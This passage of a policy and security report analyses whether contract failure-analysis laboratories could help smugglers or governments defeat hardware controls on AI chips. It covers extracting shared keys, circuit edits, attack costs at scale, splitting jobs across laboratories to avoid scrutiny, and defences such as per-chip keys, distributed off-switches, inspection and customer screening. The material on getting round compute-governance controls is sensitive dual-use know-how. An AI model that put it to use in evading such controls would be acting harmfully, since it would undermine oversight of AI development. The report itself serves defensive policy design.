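O'Gara and colleagues also note that the failure-analysis methods chipmakers depend on make attacks easier, and that electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper. Cheaper machines could reduce demand for hired laboratories, since an attacker who owns an ion beam doesn't have to answer a laboratory's questions. They could also lead to more small laboratories with few large customers to lose.

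*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes the off-switch that scatters thousands of security blocks across a chip. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret, non-governmental project with a $1 billion budget from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), which proposes a chip with an AI model permanently wired into it, estimates that equipment for physical reverse engineering costs $500,000 to $2 million to buy, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent. The project could buy the most expensive set with 0.2% of its budget, so if it hired a laboratory, it would probably do so for the staff rather than the equipment.

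The sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor inside comes from *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), which calls the design FlexHEG. Petrie and colleagues want it to withstand attacks by governments. They say it is unclear whether a government could already defeat the best enclosures on the market, or what it would cost to defeat each one. Their more modest goal is to make attacks too expensive per device to be worthwhile.

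Two other studies examine how governments could check that others are complying with an AI treaty, so they also assume that the attacker is a government. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the attacker has the chips and potentially billions of dollars to spend on evading the checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it might not need to spend that much, because individual researchers on small budgets have broken leading companies' security features several times. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component made by Intel, and an attacker who finds a flaw like that doesn't need a laboratory.

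Ansari treats failure-analysis laboratories as something only governments have. In Ansari's scheme, companies trying to avoid a licence mostly attack the software. Well-funded private groups also use electrical attacks, such as measuring a chip's power use or disturbing its voltage. Only governments edit circuits and probe wires. This division seems too strict, because a private group that could never justify buying an ion beam could pay $35,000 to $70,000 to rent one for a week, if it found somebody willing to rent it out for an attack.

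Some researchers exclude physical attacks entirely. *BARE-AI* (2026) proposes built-in monitors to protect AI hardware against deliberately induced memory errors. It leaves out microprobing on the grounds that it defeats "all non tamper resistant hardware equally".

### Tools and design knowledge

Contract laboratories have tools that could extract secrets from some chips. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* lists ion-beam milling and optical probing as ways to read out a chip's logic and memory. Researchers have done this with commercial chips, but the chips in their published work were no newer than 16 nm, at least two generations behind an H100. A buyer in mainland China would probably find only a handful of contract sites with both nanoprobing and circuit edit.

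It is much less certain that a laboratory could modify an advanced chip. Petrie argues that features on chips below 7 nm are too small for the most common ion-beam editing tools. Msscorps appears to offer edits on 5 nm chips, so this argument may no longer hold for the best-equipped laboratories. But for a commercial edit, the designer usually picks a wire that is easy to reach, whereas Petrie would put the security transistors right next to the logic they control, so that a slightly wide cut would ruin the chip.

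A laboratory without the layout file would also have to find the security circuit. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to get harder as features shrink, metal layers multiply and packages become more complex.

However, the design may be less secret than its owner hopes. Baker and colleagues cite reports that thieves have already taken much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips. A customer with stolen files could give the laboratory the design information it lacked, and having those files would also make the customer look legitimate.

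If several countries have to trust a governed chip, its security can't depend on keeping the design secret. Petrie and colleagues want the FlexHEG design to be open source so that rival governments can check it for hidden functions. An attacker could then study the guarantee processor's logic without opening a chip. A laboratory would know what to look for, though not where each wire runs in the finished product.

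### Willing and unwitting laboratories

A large laboratory that knowingly attacked a customer's chip would risk losing the chipmakers it depends on, but it could still do part of the work unknowingly. A request to photograph part of a competitor's product looks like an ordinary order. A customer without design files would find it much harder to explain a request to cut into the security circuit of a working AI processor.

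Small firms have less to lose, and some openly advertise code extraction from locked microcontrollers, but there is no evidence that any of them can work on an advanced processor. The best reason to doubt that an ordinary smuggler could buy such an attack today is that the firms with the most relevant skills also have the most to lose. This reasoning doesn't apply to a government institute, or to a private laboratory that a government can pressure.

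Baker and colleagues point out that a government hiding a data centre underwater might have to hire one of the few companies that have built an underwater data centre, and an employee could report the project or pass information to a foreign intelligence service. Few laboratories can edit an advanced chip either, and a government that hired one would face the same risk.

### How the work scales

The cost of attacking many chips depends mainly on whether a single extraction is enough or the laboratory must modify each chip and return it in working order.

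Suppose a buyer has 10,000 governed chips, and each needs ten hours on an ion beam. The job would take 100,000 tool-hours, or almost 17 years on one tool running 6,000 hours a year (about 16 hours a day). The table shows the results under other illustrative assumptions.

| Attack on 10,000 chips | Assumption | Tool-hours | Time on one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit edit, no failures | 10 hours per chip | 100,000 | 17 years |
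| Circuit edit, 59% of chips survive | 17,000 chips needed to get 10,000 working ones | 170,000 | 28 years |
| Petrie's off-switch, no failures | 5,000 edits per chip, at 10 minutes each | 8.3 million | 1,400 years |
| One secret shared by all chips | 500 hours to extract it | 500 | 1 month |

The 59% survival rate comes from making five cuts or connections per chip, each of which works nine times in ten. At that rate the buyer would ruin about 7,000 chips, worth $210 million at $30,000 each.

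With 17 tools, the laboratory could finish the 100,000-hour job in a year. If a day's rental covered one chip, the tool time would cost $50 million to $100 million at the prices in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, compared with $300 million for the chips. At ten hours per chip, the rental cost alone doesn't support Ansari's claim that editing or probing thousands of chips individually is "economically implausible" even for highly capable attackers. A buyer who couldn't get AI chips any other way might well pay a third more for them. The number of suitable machines and operators, and the number of chips they would ruin, are tighter limits than the cost.

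The off-switch makes the attack far less practical. The table is based on the assumption that each chip has 10,000 blocks and the attacker must disable half of them. Even if each edit worked 999 times in 1,000, fewer than one chip in a hundred would survive all 5,000 edits.

If every chip holds the same secret, these obstacles largely disappear. The 500 hours in the table come to three minutes per chip for 10,000 chips, and the buyer could use the same secret on a million chips without paying the laboratory more. It also wouldn't matter if the laboratory destroyed 20 chips in the process, at a cost of $600,000.

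If each chip has its own key, a smuggler who wants to fake a chip's location needs to use that chip's key to answer pings from Malaysia while the chip keeps computing in China. The laboratory would therefore have to extract each key without destroying the chip, so its work would again grow with the number of chips.

An attack can also scale without a shared secret. If a laboratory opened a few chips and found a flaw in their startup code, other people might be able to exploit it on every chip of that model without an ion beam, even if each chip had its own key. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the chips' designs so that one attack works on only some of them. They also note that AI chips last about three years and that new models appear about every two years, which limits how long a flaw stays useful if the next model fixes it.

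### How security evaluators score an attack

Evaluators who certify smartcards already treat a shared secret as a special weakness. They follow *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. They give an attack points for how hard it is to find and for how hard it is to repeat on another card, based on time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access to samples, and equipment. A higher total means a harder attack. If finding the attack reveals a master key common to all the cards, repeating it earns no points, because the instructions for repeating it already contain the key.

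ENISA compares two cases. If each card has only its own key, and the system deactivates that key within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week to extract the key is impractical. If the card contains keys for the whole system, an attack that takes a year may still succeed.

Slides from ICMC, a conference on cryptographic modules, contain a sample rating of 24 to 45 points for an attack, unless finding the attack takes so long that it becomes impractical. An attack with at least 31 points counts as beyond the attacker's reach. With a shared master key, only the 13 to 25 points for finding the attack would remain, so even the hardest version would score below 31.

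In the sample, specialised or bespoke equipment adds 3 to 5 points for finding the attack and 4 to 6 for repeating it. Hiring a laboratory should lower these scores, since the attacker can use a rare tool without buying it. But equipment contributes at most 11 of the 45 points, so the hardest version would stay above 31 even if equipment scored zero. The operator's skill might also lower the expertise score, but the laboratory would still need to know the design.

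ENISA wrote this guidance for smartcards and similar devices, so the threshold may not suit an AI chip. An attacker might work much longer to unlock thousands of $30,000 processors than to copy a bank card.

### Three views of the risk

The case for worrying about hired laboratories is that they rent out by the day equipment and expertise that an attacker would otherwise need years to build up. If the chips share a secret, the attacker needs only one laboratory, anywhere in the world, to agree to the attack or fail to notice it once. The attacker could then sell the secret to others. A control designed on the assumption that only a few governments can open a chip might then fail against any smuggling ring with enough money. For the smuggler in the Malaysian case, who had 2,400 chips to move, a $1 million laboratory bill would have come to about $420 per chip.

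This argument is strong for a badly designed chip but much weaker if each chip has its own key. The attacker would then need a laboratory to repeat the work on a large number of chips, and no laboratory is known to offer that service.

A sceptic would reply that the hired attack fails well before scale becomes a problem. A customer without the designer's files couldn't tell the laboratory where to cut, and would soon arouse suspicion in the long technical discussion that an edit requires. On this view, laboratories capable of the work would refuse it, because no smuggler's fee would make up for losing TSMC as a customer.

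The sceptic is probably right about circuit edits on advanced chips at the large Taiwanese laboratories. But the argument assumes that every capable laboratory has something to lose and that no customer has the layout files. Wintech, which says it can analyse 3 nm chips, earns less than 12% of its revenue outside mainland China, so it has little foreign business to lose. An insider can also steal a layout, as the Taiwanese manager convicted in 2024 did. The argument barely applies to extraction, because the early steps look like routine analysis.

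On a third view, contract laboratories hardly matter because the most dangerous attackers are governments, which have their own laboratories. A state laboratory needs no cover story, has no foreign customers to offend, and may already have staff with security clearances. It can spend years on one chip design and destroy hundreds of samples. Hiring a private firm would only add people who might reveal the work. If this view is right, screening contract laboratories' customers would inconvenience honest companies and miss the main threat.

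This is the most convincing view of a determined attack by a major power, but it assumes that state laboratories are as good as commercial ones at opening the latest chips. There is little public evidence either way. Commercial engineers get constant practice on new products, and Wintech describes a severe shortage of trained specialists in mainland China. A government might therefore borrow a private laboratory's staff or machines, and the laboratory might not be free to refuse. Smugglers and mid-sized companies also have reasons to unlock chips, and they don't have state laboratories.

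### Defences in the chip

The cheapest protection against one-time extraction is to give every chip its own secret key. The manufacturer has to create, install and record each key, but Nvidia already sets an identity key in the H100 at the factory, so the extra cost should be small. The issuer can also cancel a key that it knows an attacker has copied. In ENISA's example, the issuer learns of a loss because cardholders report lost cards. A smuggler would not report anything, so the issuer would have to detect the copying another way, such as by noticing two replies from different places at the same time.

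The main objection is that chips with separate keys may still depend on a central one. A licensing system needs a private key to sign its licences, and anyone who stole it could approve every chip without opening any. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together and using different signing keys for different batches of chips. In the main version of the off-switch, the chip stores only a public key, which can check a licence but not create one, so there is no secret on the chip for a laboratory to extract.

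Spreading the control through the circuit is the best protection against per-chip modification, because it multiplies the number of edits an attacker must make. Ansari doubts that the blocks can stay as small as Petrie estimates once they include protection against electrical attacks. If each needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use 5% of the transistors on an H100 instead of 0.5%, a significant share on a chip whose buyers pay for speed. Designers would also have to fit the blocks around the rest of the chip's circuitry, and the chip would have to send out about ten kilobytes of data for its licence requests. Owners who keep their data centres off the internet might object to sending this data.

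Reliability is a more serious objection. The blocks exist to stop the chip when something is wrong, so a design error could shut down the chips of thousands of lawful customers. Copies of the same block could also share a flaw, in which case an attacker would need to find only that one flaw. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip, but this gives the designer more circuits to get right.

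FlexHEG instead uses sensors in the enclosure to detect an intrusion, erase the secrets and disable the chip. IBM already sells sealed security modules with the highest US government rating, but they produce much less heat than an AI processor. The design would make maintenance harder, and a false alarm could destroy an expensive chip. It might disable the chip by permanently setting thousands or millions of tiny switches called antifuses. Petrie and colleagues ask whether an automated ion beam could quickly repair them. The best-equipped failure-analysis laboratories would be well placed to test this before anyone relied on the design.

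### Inspecting installed chips

Inspectors could look for modified chips in data centres. If 1% of a site's chips had been edited, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Inspectors might have to take the sampled chips apart to find the edit, and 300 chips at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, before laboratory fees. X-rays would be cheaper and leave the chips usable, but would be too coarse to show a cut wire.

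Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up this kind of examination by stripping several copies of a chip to different depths, so that teams can photograph the layers at the same time. This would require more machines and destroy more chips. Contract laboratories could do much of the work, since they already have the equipment and a reputation for settling disputes between companies. The countries involved would have to agree on which laboratories to trust, and the Chinese government, for example, might not accept one in Hsinchu, Taiwan.

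The main objection to inspection is that it covers only the chips inspectors can reach. A smuggled chip may be in a building they don't know about. One-time extraction also leaves the installed chips untouched, so inspectors would find no edit. Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler check that governments could start now, in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could reveal that an owner had sent some to a laboratory, although data centres remove faulty chips all the time. The check requires governments to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

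### Screening customers

Ansari describes proposed "know your customer" rules under which a cloud company would check who a customer is, who owns it, who runs it and what it wants the computing power for. A laboratory could ask similar questions before accepting a governed chip. It could also require proof that the customer has a right to submit the chip, such as a letter from the chip's designer or a purchase record with a serial number that the designer could check.

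For most orders this would add little work, because chip designers can easily show that they own their own products. It would be harder on laboratories that promise results within a day, and on small firms whose chips have passed through several resellers. Some customers would also object to telling Nvidia that they were studying its products. Requiring the designer's consent for every order could block patent and competitor studies that the law allows. A narrower rule could accept proof of lawful purchase for ordinary analysis and require the designer's consent only for work on the security circuits.

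The strongest objection to screening is that it works only at laboratories that do it. A state institute could ignore the rule, and an attacker with $2 million could buy the equipment. A customer could also divide a job among several laboratories so that none saw enough to become suspicious. Cloud companies face the same problem. Ansari cites a calculation from the research organisation RAND that someone could have split the training of BLOOM, a large language model, into 58 smaller jobs. Laboratories could catch some of these customers by comparing orders, but their confidentiality terms are an obstacle. They could reveal less by sharing only the serial numbers of the governed chips they receive, but an attacker could send each laboratory a different chip.

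Screening could, however, be introduced much sooner than new enforcement hardware, which would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread by the estimate Ansari cites. The Commerce Department already requires companies that package and test advanced chips to investigate some of their customers, and it could extend that rule to failure analysis. Until the new hardware is widespread, the most valuable thing for a laboratory to protect would be the identity keys in chips already in use.
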